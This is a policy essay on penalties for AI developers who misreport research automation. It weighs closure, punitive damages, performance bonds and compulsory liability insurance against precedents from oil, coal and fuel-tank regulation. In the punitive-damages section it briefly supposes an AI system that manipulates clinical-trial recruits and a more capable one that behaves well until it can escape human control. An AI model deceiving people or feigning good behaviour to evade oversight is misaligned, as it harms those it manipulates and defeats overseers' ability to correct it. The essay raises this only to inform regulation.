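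ARI's proposed protection for good-faith corrections is sensible for honest errors, but a developer could lie, profit for a few quarters and then correct the lie as if it were a mistake. A penalty discount that shrinks with every quarter of delay, and disappears once the regulator has announced an audit, would make this less attractive and encourage developers to come forward while the information is still useful.

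### Taking away permission to operate

A fine can take only $1 billion of the small developer's $5 billion market value. The other $4 billion comes from future profits, which the company can earn only while the law allows it to operate. Closing the company and collecting the maximum fine would cost shareholders as much as a bankruptcy, $1.25 billion on average, which exceeds the $1 billion gain. Closure without the fine would cost them $1 billion on average, which only equals the gain.

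Public bodies already use sanctions of this kind. Mylovanov and Zapechelnyuk mention a supplier that made about $106,000 by tampering with more than 55,000 food baskets meant for Syria. The US Agency for International Development barred the supplier from further work. An AI regulator could bar a developer from training new models, selling existing ones, or both. In the United States, legislators would first have to give the regulator that power, because developers there don't hold operating licences that it could revoke.

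The company might offer to pay for a reprieve, and the regulator could be as tempted to settle as it is when a fine would ruin the company. The statute should therefore forbid the regulator from accepting such an offer.

Mistakes matter more with closure than with fines. If the regulator wrongly closes an honest small developer after one report in 20, lying adds only 20 percentage points to the risk of closure. Twenty percent of $5 billion is $1 billion, so the deterrent only just balances the gain from lying. An honest company that files every quarter would also have a 19% chance of being shut down by mistake within a year. Permanent closure therefore needs very strong proof of a deliberate lie. A temporary suspension could require less proof because the regulator can reverse it.

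### The withdrawal of two Anthropic models in June 2026

The American government has shown it is willing to force a leading developer's best models off the market. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 after an export-control order of June 12, according to The Express Tribune's *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026). Miller (2026) reported in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on June 30 after reviewing national security concerns. Customers began to regain access the next day.

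Nothing suggests that the suspension order punished a false report. *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* (Zafar, 2026) reports that the department never explained the order. A suspension without a stated reason does nothing to encourage honest reporting, because a developer can't tell whether an honest report would have prevented it.

The episode is better evidence of how long such a measure might last. The models were unavailable for 19 days. If the large developer, with $50 billion in turnover, had to stop all sales for that long, it would lose about $2.6 billion. At a 25% detection probability, that loss would deter misreporting only if the gain were below $650 million. The stop would have to last about 19 months to cost the company $80 billion in sales. Customers who left permanently would add to the loss, but Anthropic's experience suggests that a short interruption does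 little lasting harm. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion when it listed its shares less than five months later.

A suspension also harms users. Suppose the large developer's customers get twice as much value from its products as they pay for them. Their net benefit is then $50 billion a year, so they would lose up to $2.6 billion in 19 days and $80 billion in 19 months, but less if they could switch to other products. The June order covered only two models, so Anthropic's customers could still use its older models or those of its rivals. But a government that closed a developer that hospitals and banks relied on would face pressure to relent within days.

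The small developer sells $200 million a year, so on the same assumption its closure would cost customers at most that much each year. The threat of closure is therefore most believable against small developers, which are also the ones that fines can't deter.

A regulator could punish a large developer without cutting off its users by stopping its research and leaving its existing products on sale. This would reduce the developer's expected future profits, which account for most of its share price. The regulator would also have to monitor the developer's computing closely, because a developer that has hidden its research once may well try again.

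### Punitive damages for near misses

A fine or suspension for misreporting requires someone to discover the lie. In *Your AI Breaks It?*, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a penalty triggered by an accident instead. Courts can't collect adequate damages after a catastrophe, so he wants them to charge developers for the risk beforehand. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that shows a catastrophe was possible, the developer would compensate the victims and also pay punitive damages.

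His example is an AI system that a drug company uses to run a clinical trial. When the system struggles to recruit participants honestly, it manipulates people into taking part, and some suffer terrible side effects. Neither the drug company nor the developer wanted this. A more capable system with the same fault might have behaved well until it had a chance to escape human control, so the injuries are evidence of a much larger danger.

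How well this works depends on how many such warnings there are for each catastrophe. Weil explains that with 1,000 warnings per catastrophe, punitive damages could cover harms up to 1,000 times the most that anyone could collect in a single case. With ten warnings, they could cover harms only up to ten times that amount.

| Large developer, disaster costing $10 trillion | 1,000 warnings per disaster | 10 warnings per disaster |
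|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages needed per warning | $10 billion | $1 trillion |
| Amount the developer could pay | $10 billion | $100 billion |
| Warnings expected from an added disaster risk of 0.1% | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average cost to the developer | $10 billion | $1 billion |

Ordinary damages after the disaster would cost the large developer only $100 million on average, so punitive damages would be a great improvement even in the less favourable case. With 1,000 warnings, punitive damages would offset half of its $20 billion gain from lying, so the fine could be $40 billion instead of $80 billion. The small developer could pay only a tenth of the $10 billion award.

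One objection is that developers would learn to prevent the small harms that serve as warnings without reducing the risk of catastrophe. A developer could train its system never to manipulate patients, for example, but leave it just as likely to deceive people when more was at stake. A catastrophe would be just as likely, and fewer people would expect it. Courts could try to prevent this by awarding punitive damages only where the cheapest way of avoiding the small harm would also have reduced the large risk. But to apply that test, a judge would need to understand why the system misbehaved, which even the developer may not know.

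If a minor incident could cost a developer $10 billion in court, the developer has much more to gain by leaving similar incidents out of its reports. A discount on punitive damages for developers that had already told the regulator about the fault would reduce that temptation, for the same reason that a reduced fine encourages confessions.

The other main objection is that courts can't estimate the risk. The right award is the cost of the disaster divided by the number of warnings per disaster. For a $10 trillion disaster, the award would be $100 billion if an expert witness puts that number at 100, but $1 billion if another puts it at 10,000. Weil accepts that courts would have to make such estimates and wants safety researchers to develop methods for them. Until they do, a jury would have little basis for choosing between the two figures.

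American law would also have to change a good deal. Courts generally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of more than nine times the compensation would be constitutional. If the injured patients received $50 million, the ruling would suggest a ceiling of about $450 million, and a statute couldn't simply override it.

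Weil does not claim his proposal would work if warnings were rare. In that case, he writes, governments may need to consider requiring approval before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for medicines. The regulator could then also punish a developer that lied by withdrawing its approval.

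## Requiring a bond in advance

Penalties don't deter the small developer from lying because nobody can take more than $1 billion from it afterwards. A regulator could instead require a performance bond, which is money, or a third party's guarantee, that a company lodges in advance and forfeits if it breaks a duty. Oil producers post bonds to cover the cost of sealing their wells, and coal companies post them to cover the cost of restoring the land. An AI developer could post one that it would forfeit if it failed to report research automation truthfully.

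### How a reporting bond would work

The developer would have to post the bond before training any model large enough to fall under the reporting rules. Texas ties its oil and gas bonds to an operating licence that producers renew every year. Legislators would have to create a similar licence for AI developers or make it illegal to train these models without a bond.

The regulator would also have to decide which forms of security to accept. The Railroad Commission of Texas, which regulates the state's oil and gas industry, takes cash, a letter of credit (a bank's promise to pay) or a bond from a surety, a company that guarantees for a fee that its client will meet an obligation. Under the commission's standard bond form, the producer and the surety jointly owe the state a fixed sum unless the producer plugs its wells and cleans up its pollution.

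A reporting bond would be returned on a different condition, that nobody proves a misreport. After a suspicious audit, the regulator would send the developer its evidence and hear the reply. An independent tribunal would then decide whether the report was false and whether the developer knew it was. If it found both, the bank holding the money would pay it to the treasury. Otherwise the developer would get the money back, with interest, a fixed time after the last report that the bond covered.

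Few proposals would require AI developers to post a bond, and the closest ones secure promises other than truthful reporting. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could credibly commit to restraint in AI, including by handing money, assets or computing resources to a third party and recovering them only if it kept its word. But a politically acceptable deposit might be small compared with the benefits of powerful AI, and a country with powerful AI might be able to steal the deposit back.

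In the mathematical model of *Resourced Authority* (2026), a company that deploys an authorised AI agent loses its bond when someone verifies that the agent did harm. The bond therefore works like damages paid in advance. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that AI agents themselves could deposit computing time and lose it for breaking a contract, but leaves the details to later work. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which are a form of insurance.

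### Whose money is at risk

If the small developer moves its own $1 billion into an escrow account, its owners still have only $1 billion to lose, so the expected penalty stays at $250 million and lying is still profitable. The deposit would still help the regulator, because the developer couldn't spend the money before the case ended and suppliers couldn't claim it in a bankruptcy. But the developer needs that cash to stay in business.

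A bond adds to deterrence only if it brings in money beyond the payable assets. The small developer needs to face a fine of $4 billion, so the bond has to supply another $3 billion. If the shareholders put that in, a 25% chance of losing $4 billion costs them $1 billion on average, which matches the gain from lying. Assuming a financing cost of 8%, locking up $3 billion costs $240 million a year, more than the developer's annual sales of $200 million. If the deposit earned 4% interest, the net cost would still be $120 million a year.

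If a lender supplies the $3 billion and has no claim on the shareholders, the lender bears the loss when the regulator proves a lie. The owners lose the same $1 billion as before and still expect to come out $750 million ahead.

A surety creates the same problem unless it protects itself. It would expect to lose $750 million on a developer that it knew would lie, so it would charge at least that much, refuse the business, or ask the owners for collateral. Sureties usually require clients to repay whatever the surety pays out, and often ask the owners to guarantee the repayment personally. Owners who agree give up part of the protection of limited liability by contract. A surety that can't tell honest developers from dishonest ones, and asks for no such guarantee, will charge them all the same fee. That fee may drive some developers out of business, but it gives the rest no reason to tell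 the truth.

With *g* as the gain from misreporting and *p* as the detection probability, the required bond is:

*g* ÷ *p* − payable assets

| Detection probability | Fine the small developer must face | Bond needed | Yearly cost at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $10 billion | $9 billion | $720 million |
| 25% | $4 billion | $3 billion | $240 million |
| 50% | $2 billion | $1 billion | $80 million |
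| 80% | $1.25 billion | $250 million | $20 million |

Auditing every report instead of half of them would raise detection from 25% to 50% and cut the cost of the bond by $160 million a year. Unless the extra audits cost more than that, a regulator should audit all of a bonded developer's reports before asking for a larger bond.

On these figures, the large developer doesn't need a bond, because its $100 billion in payable assets exceeds the $80 billion fine. A regulator might still want some of the money set aside in case the developer spends it or pledges it to lenders. Setting aside the full $80 billion would cost $6.4 billion a year, about 13% of the developer's sales.

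A bond would not avoid the legal limits on penalties either. It only secures a penalty that a statute allows, so if the maximum fine is $1 million, a $3 billion bond secures only $1 million. A developer could also challenge the loss of its bond on the same constitutional ground as in *Bajakajian*, the case about the undeclared cash, because that case concerned a forfeiture.

### Which companies would leave

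An honest small developer would also have to find $240 million a year, and its investors might prefer to sell or close it. Whether that would be harmful depends on why the company was profitable. In economist Judson Boomhower's model of oil and gas production, limited liability lowers the costs of producers that could never pay for their accidents. They then drill sites that aren't worth drilling once accident damage is included, and they win some better sites from safer competitors. A bond is meant to drive out producers that survive only because of that advantage.

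Some of the companies that leave will be harmless. Sureties have to investigate each client, and the expense can push the price of a bond above the expected loss. The departures would also leave the government more dependent on a few large developers, which makes its threats against them harder to believe.

The best evidence on which firms leave an industry when bonds are required comes from Texas. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower, 2019) studies a 2001 law that required the state's oil and gas producers to post bonds. Each producer had to comply when it renewed its licence between March 2002 and February 2003. The state assigned the renewal months, so producers couldn't choose when to comply, and Boomhower could compare bonded and unbonded producers in the same month.

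The requirement raised the share of producers leaving the industry that year by five to seven percentage points, from about 10% (Boomhower, *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*).

| Outcome in Texas | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth of producers leaving in a year | 16.5% | 28.3% |
| Largest fifth of producers leaving in a year | 7.0% | 7.1% |
| Wells that departing producers left unplugged | About 16 a month | About 3 a month |

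Output from the smallest 80% of producers fell by only about 5% when they became bonded. Many good wells changed hands instead of closing. Among the smaller producers, 12.8% of the best leases got a new operator in the year of the change, compared with 3.9% in the surrounding years. Most of the production moved to larger companies with better environmental records.

Violations of water-protection rules fell by about 23%, and blowouts, in which a well gushes out of control, fell by 69%. These figures compare the years before and after the law passed, so something else could have contributed. Boomhower's comparison with neighbouring Louisiana put the fall in blowouts at 51%. According to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019), violations fell among small drillers but hardly changed among large ones. That pattern is consistent with the bond being the cause, because large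 drillers could already pay for their damage.

By 2003, supporters of a bill to loosen the rules were arguing that many small producers could not buy a bond at a reasonable cost, according to the Texas House Research Organization.

The Texas results are good evidence of which AI developers would leave the market if they had to post bonds, but weaker evidence of whether the rest would behave better. An inspector can see whether a driller has plugged a well, and an insurer can look up the driller's past violations before setting a premium. Nobody has a comparable record of false reports by AI developers.

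### Bonds that were too small

Texas requires bonds, but the state still faces a bill for abandoned wells. Cowan (2026) reports in *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* that this bill has reached a record $202 million because there are more abandoned wells, they are deeper, and the work costs more.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in 2019 that bonds for oil and gas wells on federal land averaged only $2,122 per well, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2025). Resources for the Future's *Federal Orphaned Oil and Gas Well Program Provided Benefits* reports an average clean-up cost of $67,000 per site in six states. At those averages, a producer would save almost $65,000 by forfeiting the bond instead of cleaning up. Carbon Tracker estimates that plugging 2.6 million onshore wells across the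 country would cost $280 billion, and that states hold surety bonds for less than 1% of that cost.

The full clean-up cost isn't always the right amount for a bond. *Costs and Benefits of Decommissioning Orphaned Oil and Gas Wells* (2026) examined about 2,150 sites and found that cleaning up most of them cost more than it was worth to society. Still, a bond of 3% of the clean-up cost is too low on almost any view.

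Regulators had not adjusted the federal minimum bonds for inflation since the 1950s and 1960s. They raised them in June 2024, but a June 2026 proposal could reverse the increase, according to Taxpayers for Common Sense (2026). ProPublica's *Oil Companies Must Set Aside More Money to Plug Wells* found that the higher bonds were based partly on a federal employee's miscalculation of the average clean-up cost, which left taxpayers exposed to roughly $400 million more than they should have been.

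A fixed bond would go out of date much faster with AI. If the small developer's gain from misreporting rose from $1 billion to $1.5 billion, the required bond would rise from $3 billion to $5 billion, assuming the developer's payable assets stayed the same. The regulator would need a formula for recalculating the bond every quarter, perhaps based on the developer's spending on computing.

Companies can also escape a clean-up duty by selling the asset. *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, NBER, 2026) tracks hundreds of thousands of wells in four states from 1992 to 2023. Low-value wells tended to move to smaller companies, and idle wells that had changed hands were five percentage points less likely to have been plugged five years later. Some buyers may have run old wells more cheaply, but the pattern also fits sellers getting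 rid of a liability. A developer could sell an automated research unit for the same reason, so the regulator should keep the seller's bond until the buyer has lodged one just as good.

### Coal companies that guaranteed themselves

American law lets states accept a "self-bond" from a coal company, a promise to pay for restoring the land without posting collateral. To qualify, a company needs a record of solvency and must pass one of several financial tests, such as having a net worth of at least $10 million. Its self-bonds cannot exceed a quarter of its net worth in the United States.

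Between August 2015 and April 2016, the country's three largest coal companies, Peabody Energy, Arch Coal and Alpha Natural Resources, filed for bankruptcy. Their self-bonds were promises backed only by their own assets. These totaled about $2 billion according to GAO's *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), or $2.3 billion according to *Now is the time to end self-bonding* by WORC, a group that campaigns against the practice.

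In 2015 Wyoming decided that Alpha no longer qualified to self-bond and ordered it to replace its $411 million self-bond, but Alpha filed for bankruptcy first. The state let it keep mining without a valid bond, because Alpha was more likely to pay for restoring its mines if they stayed open, and accepted a priority claim of $61 million in case the company closed. Audubon's *Here’s the Ugly Mess Coal’s Decline Could Leave Behind* explains that Arch still qualified when it entered bankruptcy because Wyoming had looked at a subsidiary's accounts instead of the whole group's.

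Alpha replaced its self-bond about 17 months after the order, and by October 2017 the other two had replaced theirs or were expected to. But the public carried the risk during the bankruptcies, which is when a bond is supposed to protect it. GAO asked Congress to end self-bonding, and according to GAO, Congress had not done so as of February 2026.

A self-bond from an AI developer would be just as worthless, since it would be a second claim on the assets already available to pay a penalty. A guarantee from one of the developer's investors would be better, unless the investor's wealth depended on AI shares. If those shares crashed, the developer and its guarantor could fail together.

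Ordinary sureties fail too. One that became insolvent owed Alabama $760,000, of which the state had collected $127,000 by May 2017. A $3 billion reporting bond would probably have to be split among several sureties.

### Shortage of cash and the temptation to seize the bond

Perrings argued in *Environmental Bonds and Environmental Research in Innovative Activities* (1989) that companies have little incentive to look for the harms of an unprecedented activity. He and Robert Costanza later proposed bonds equal to the largest damage such an activity might plausibly do, with refunds as the company showed that the danger was smaller. Financing alone for a bond covering the $10 trillion AI disaster would cost $800 billion a year. A reporting bond is feasible only because its size depends on what the developer gains by lying.

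*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991 working paper, published in a journal in 1993) replied with lessons from research on employment. Economists had long wondered why employers don't ask workers to post bonds against slacking. One reason is that workers don't have the cash. Another is that an employer holding the money is tempted to falsely accuse a good worker of slacking and keep it. Courts may also refuse to enforce a contract with a heavy penalty.

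A company can borrow or hire a surety more easily than a worker can, which partly answers the first objection. But the loan or guarantee deters only if the owners ultimately bear the loss. The regulator could let a developer pay its bond in instalments, but it would then have the least at stake in its early years, when it may be most desperate to grow.

The usual answer to the second objection is to have an independent tribunal decide the case and the treasury receive the payment, so that the regulator gains nothing from a false accusation. The regulator also has some reason to protect its reputation, since developers would stop cooperating if it seized bonds unfairly. I would not rely much on reputation where a government deals with only a few developers and is already in dispute with one of them.

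In the coal cases, regulators were too lenient. They hesitated to demand an adequate bond because it might put a struggling company out of business, and an AI regulator could be similarly reluctant with a promising startup.

A bond also makes wrongful fines more expensive for honest developers. At the earlier rate of one wrongful fine per 20 honest reports, the small developer's fine has to be $5 billion, so the bond rises to $4 billion. An honest developer then loses an average of $250 million per report to wrongful fines. Without a bond it would lose $50 million, because no one could collect more than $1 billion from it.

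### What should trigger forfeiture, and when the bond goes back

A disputed metric is a poor trigger for a bond. Two honest auditors could disagree about Anthropic's figure of 26% for research led by Claude, and if $4 billion depended on that figure, the developer would contest every category.

Breaches that leave clearer evidence would work better, such as deleting logs that the developer had to keep, leaving a computing cluster out of its report, or giving its board one figure and the regulator another. A tribunal can decide whether a developer did any of these things without settling what "led" means.

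A narrow trigger misses some lies. If only half of the lies that auditors can now prove involve a breach of this kind, the detection probability falls from 25% to 12.5%. The required bond then rises to $7 billion and its yearly cost to $560 million. Tighter record-keeping rules would restore some of the lost detection probability, because a developer would have to break more of them to hide the same lie.

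The date of the bond's return raises a separate problem, as it does in coal mining. Coal regulators are not allowed to approve a mine that they expect to cause long-term water pollution, so the original bond does not cover treatment. If pollution appears late in the mine's life, the operator may no longer have the money to treat it. GAO found that, of more than 450 bonds that coal companies forfeited between July 2007 and June 2016, 52% covered the cost of restoration and 22% did not. Officials had not yet determined whether the rest were sufficient.

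Harm from AI could also appear after the developer gets its bond back. This weakens deterrence only slightly, because the developer forfeits the bond for lying, whether or not harm has occurred, and holding the bond until a disaster would barely raise the chance of exposing the lie. The $4 billion bond would do little for the victims of a $10 trillion disaster, since it would cover 0.04% of their losses.

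Holding the bond longer gives former employees and later audits more time to expose a lie. Suppose that holding it for three years instead of one raised the detection probability from 25% to 40%. The required bond would fall to $1.5 billion, but financing it for three years would cost $360 million, compared with $240 million to finance the larger bond for one year. Deferring executives' pay would keep some money at risk for longer without tying up the company's cash.

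A single bond could cover a series of quarterly reports, which would spread the cost. But the developer can forfeit it only once, so after one serious lie the bond would not discourage another. A separate bond for each report would solve this, but the small developer could not afford the $960 million a year that four $3 billion bonds would cost.

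## Requiring liability insurance

A performance bond secures the fine for a false report but does little about the damages for harm. Liability insurance covers those damages. In return for a yearly premium, an insurer promises to compensate the people its customer injures, up to an agreed limit. If the law required this insurance for training a frontier model, even a developer that could never cover the damages from a disaster would have to pay each year for the risk of causing one.

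### Paying for the risk in advance

The following arithmetic comes from Shavell's *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (2005). Someone with $100,000 has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance they can lose only $100,000, so their expected liability is $1,000, a tenth of the expected harm. If they have to buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium, which equals the insurer's expected payout with nothing added for costs or profit, is $5,000. Compulsory insurance can also strengthen the incentive to take care. A precaution that lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points reduces an uninsured person's expected liability by $100, but it reduces the premium by $500 if the insurer can observe the precaution.

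The small developer's lie adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a $10 trillion disaster. Without insurance, that extra risk costs the company $1 million on average. With $20 billion of cover, which Trout takes to be about the most commercial insurers could provide, the fair premium would rise by $20 million. Compulsory cover would therefore make the added risk about twenty times as expensive for the company.

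Even so, $20 million is far less than the $10 billion of expected harm and only 2% of what the small developer gains by lying. Cancelling that gain would take $1 trillion of cover, roughly the combined capital of all American property and casualty insurers. The change would barely affect the large developer, since the added risk already costs it $100 million in expected damages.

The premium rises only if the insurer knows about the automation that the developer has hidden from the regulator. A developer that lies to the regulator will probably send the insurer the same false figures, in which case its premium won't rise.

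The case for insurance is stronger for harm itself. In *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?*, Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) found that insurance could produce the right amount of care where fines after an accident could not, because small firms escaped the fines by going bankrupt. Firms pay premiums before an accident happens, so they can't avoid them by going bankrupt afterwards.

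### Insurance or a minimum level of assets

A regulator could instead exclude companies that are too poor to pay for the harm they might do. Shavell compares this approach with requiring insurance. Under an asset rule, nobody may take part in an activity without a set amount of wealth. Under an insurance rule, a person's cover and remaining assets must together reach the set amount, so people who are rich enough don't need to buy insurance.

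If insurers can observe how careful people are, the best insurance rule is better than the best asset rule. It admits people who can afford a premium but not the full sum, and it gives them more reason to be careful. If insurers can't observe care, either rule can be better, and Shavell gives an example of each case (with amounts multiplied here by 1,000 and put into dollars).

In one example, each participant has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful they are. Some would gain $5,000 from the activity and others $15,000. The expected harm is $10,000, so only those who would gain $15,000 should take part. An asset rule has to set the minimum at $50,000, because anyone with less expects to lose under $5,000 and would take part even for the smaller gain. But this minimum also excludes people who would gain $15,000 and own, say, $30,000. Compulsory insurance for the full harm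 costs everyone $10,000, which deters those who would gain $5,000 and allows anyone else who can pay to take part.

In the other example, a precaution costing $2,490 cuts the chance of causing $100,000 of harm from 15% to 10%. Someone with $50,000 at stake takes it because it reduces their expected loss by $2,500. If they must buy insurance at a price that doesn't depend on care, even a $1,000 premium leaves them with only $49,000 to lose. The precaution then saves them $2,450 on average, less than it costs, so they stop taking it. An asset rule of $50,000 would have kept them careful.

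A rule requiring $20 billion in assets would force the small developer to close or sell itself to a richer company. An insurance rule would let it continue if it could afford the premium. If the yearly chance of a claim for the full $20 billion were 0.5%, a fair premium would be $100 million, or half of its sales. Investors might lend it that money against future profits. Shavell thinks companies' ability to borrow makes full compulsory cover more suitable for them than for individuals, again if insurers can observe how much care they take. He also thinks such rules tend to do more harm than good where the likely victims are a company's own customers, since customers can consider the danger when they buy. However, most victims of an AI disaster would not be the developer's customers.

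Shavell assumed that people control how likely an accident is. Kim and Koh (2019), in *Minimum Asset and Liability Insurance Requirements on Judgment-Proof Individuals*, assumed instead that people control how bad it is, and found that completely banning judgment-proof people from the activity can then be the best policy. AI developers control both. They affect the likelihood of an accident by deciding how thoroughly to test an agent, and its severity by deciding how many copies to run and how quickly staff can stop them.

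The large developer has $100 billion, so Shavell's rule would exempt it from a $20 billion requirement. The exemption may be a good thing, because insurance can make a rich company less careful. Suppose the developer could lower the chance of a $10 billion accident by one percentage point. Without insurance, the precaution would save it $100 million on average. If an insurer paid the whole claim and charged the same premium either way, the precaution would save the developer nothing. An insurer can reduce this moral hazard by making the developer pay the first few billion dollars of any claim, or by charging it less if it takes precautions.

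### Why insurance rarely pays for a lie

If an insurer paid the small developer's $4 billion fine and charged honest and dishonest developers the same premium, lying would cost the developer nothing. American law mostly prevents this. Under section 533 of California's Insurance Code, an insurer is not liable for a loss caused by its customer's wilful act. Section 533.5 also bars insurers from paying penalties or restitution in cases that the Attorney General brings under the Unfair Competition Law. OpenAI therefore could not have an insurer pay what California is demanding under that law over the Hugging Face attack.

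Insurers have their own reason to refuse to cover fines for misreporting. A developer chooses whether to lie, and the developers most eager to buy this cover would be those that had already decided to. Insurers can set a price for fire cover, by contrast, because most customers don't want a fire.

The law is less clear about whether insurance can cover fines for careless mistakes. SB 53 allows a fine for a false statement that was honest but unreasonable, and section 533 bars insurance only for wilful acts. Courts in some states also let insurers pay punitive damages. A legislature that wants developers to pay their own fines should write that into the reporting law.

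The insurer won't pay the fine, but its inspectors may help to expose a false report. Suppose they have a 20% chance of doing so, independently of the regulator's 25%. The chance that at least one of them exposes it is then 40%, so the fine needed to deter the large developer falls from $80 billion to $50 billion. For the small developer it falls from $4 billion to $2.5 billion, which is still far more than the company could pay.

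AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues for this kind of inspector. Nearly every American state requires drivers to have liability insurance, and because car insurers pay the claims, they fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. A private verifier that owes nothing after an accident has less reason to be accurate. With AI, though, a misreport of this size puts only $20 million a year of the insurer's money at risk. That would pay for many inspectors, but the insurer has no reason to spend more. It might also withhold its findings to avoid losing a customer, so the law would have to require it to report them to the regulator.

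### Cancelling the cover

An insurer can usually cancel a policy from the start if the customer made a material false statement when buying it. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a court in Illinois to cancel the cyber insurance of International Control Services, an electronics company that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had said it protected its systems with multi-factor authentication, a second check on top of a password. Travelers discovered after the attack that the check protected only the firewall. The company agreed to give up the policy.

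The threat of cancellation best deters an AI developer from lying when the possible accident is of moderate size. Suppose the small developer has a 2% chance of facing a $5 billion claim. Unless insurance covered the claim, its shareholders would lose the whole company, worth $5 billion. If the insurer had an even chance of discovering the lie while investigating the claim, lying would cost the shareholders another $50 million on average. After a $10 trillion disaster, they would lose everything whether or not the policy was valid, so the threat of cancellation would not deter them from lying.

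But it would leave the victims with even less. In many places, compulsory motor insurance deals with this by making the insurer pay the victim first and then recover the money from the driver who lied. An insurer that paid out $20 billion and then pursued the small developer would recover $1 billion at best.

Cancelling the policy before any accident is a much stronger sanction, because a developer without compulsory cover would have to stop. Closure would cost the small developer's shareholders $4 billion. With a 40% chance of detection, their expected loss is $1.6 billion, which exceeds the $1 billion gain.

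An insurer left to itself would probably not cancel the policy of a developer that lied. It could add $20 million to the premium and keep the customer, and if it did cancel, a competitor might insure the developer instead. To make the threat of cancellation believable, the law would have to forbid every insurer from covering a developer after a tribunal had found that it lied deliberately. That ban would amount to a government closure order, with the same danger of closing an honest company by mistake.

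### What insurers are willing to sell

Commercial cover for AI developers is far below $20 billion. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks. One person familiar with the policy thought the real figure was much lower. OpenAI had also discussed setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurance company owned by the business it insures.

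Other insurers were moving away from covering AI. The Financial Times reported a month later that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies, although AIG had no immediate plans to use such exclusions. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. Specialist insurers and many start-ups were trying to provide the missing coverage, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026).

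Most insurers neither explicitly cover AI losses nor exclude them. Researchers at RAND, a policy institute, reviewed insurers' filings with state regulators, incident databases, lawsuits and state laws. They sorted insurers into those that cover AI losses, those that exclude them and those whose policies don't mention them. Hinton (2026) reports in *RAND Read The Filings. Most Carriers Are Silent On AI Losses* that the last group was the largest. RAND inferred the size of that group by elimination, so the count is approximate.

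A policy that doesn't mention a risk can seem to cover it until someone makes a claim. Merck, a drug company, lost about $1.4 billion in the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017. Its property policies covered all risks except a few listed ones, but its insurers refused to pay, arguing that the attack was an act of war. A New Jersey appeals court rejected that argument in 2023, and the parties settled in January 2024. By then, insurers had begun to explicitly exclude attacks by states. A large AI loss could likewise lead insurers to withdraw cover just as lawmakers were calling for it.

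Anthropic warned investors in its October 2026 prospectus, filed before its listing, that its policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for losses from AI incidents, according to Zeballos-Roig (2026), in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) adds that, in the company's view, the entire insurance industry might lack the money or the expertise to cover such harm. Companies list every risk they can think of in a prospectus, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning alone is weak evidence. But Sellers (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*, reports that Anthropic's insurance has already failed to cover the full amount of a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic has also promised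 some customers unlimited compensation for losses, and after a disaster those customers would claim against the same assets as the victims.

Insurers worry most about many claims arriving at once. An executive at the insurance broker Aon told the Financial Times that the industry could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million at one company using an AI agent, but not 1,000 or 10,000 losses from a single mistake by the agent's developer. If thousands of businesses use the same model, one fault can harm all of them at the same time, and the premiums from unaffected customers can't cover the claims.

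### What happened to Michigan's fuel tanks

The best evidence that premiums can prevent harm comes from filling stations. Federal rules of the late 1980s required the owners of underground fuel tanks to show that they could pay for leaks, usually with at least $1 million of coverage per leak. Many stations were small businesses, and cleaning up a bad leak could cost more than the station would ever earn. Michigan, Illinois and Indiana set up state funds that charged every station the same amount, even though an old steel tank was much more likely to leak than a double-walled one.

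By the mid-1990s the funds in Michigan and Illinois were insolvent. Illinois raised its petrol tax to rescue its fund. Michigan closed its fund, so stations there had to buy private insurance, which cost less for safer tanks.

*Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2011) used 14 years of records from individual stations to measure the difference this made. The share of Michigan's tanks that leaked fell by more than 20% relative to neighbouring states that kept their funds. This meant over 3,000 fewer leaks in eight years, which would have cost about $125,000 each to clean up, or roughly $400 million in total. Owners closed or replaced risky tanks before they leaked because doing so reduced their premiums.

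The comparison is a good one. Any owner would take the subsidised state fund where there was one, so private insurance had not simply attracted the more careful owners. Michigan had also expected more leaks than its neighbours, so it was not already likely to have a better record. The study counts reported leaks, and an owner worried about premiums might not have reported one, but that could bring a fine of $11,000 a day. Insurance therefore worked alongside this fine and did not replace it.

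However, the study compares well-priced insurance with badly priced insurance and doesn't examine uninsured companies. Tanks are also easy to insure, because an insurer can find out a tank's age and material, and data from thousands of leaks a year show how much each matters. No such record exists for AI disasters, and experts don't agree on which ways of using research agents make a disaster less likely.

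### The warning from cyber insurance

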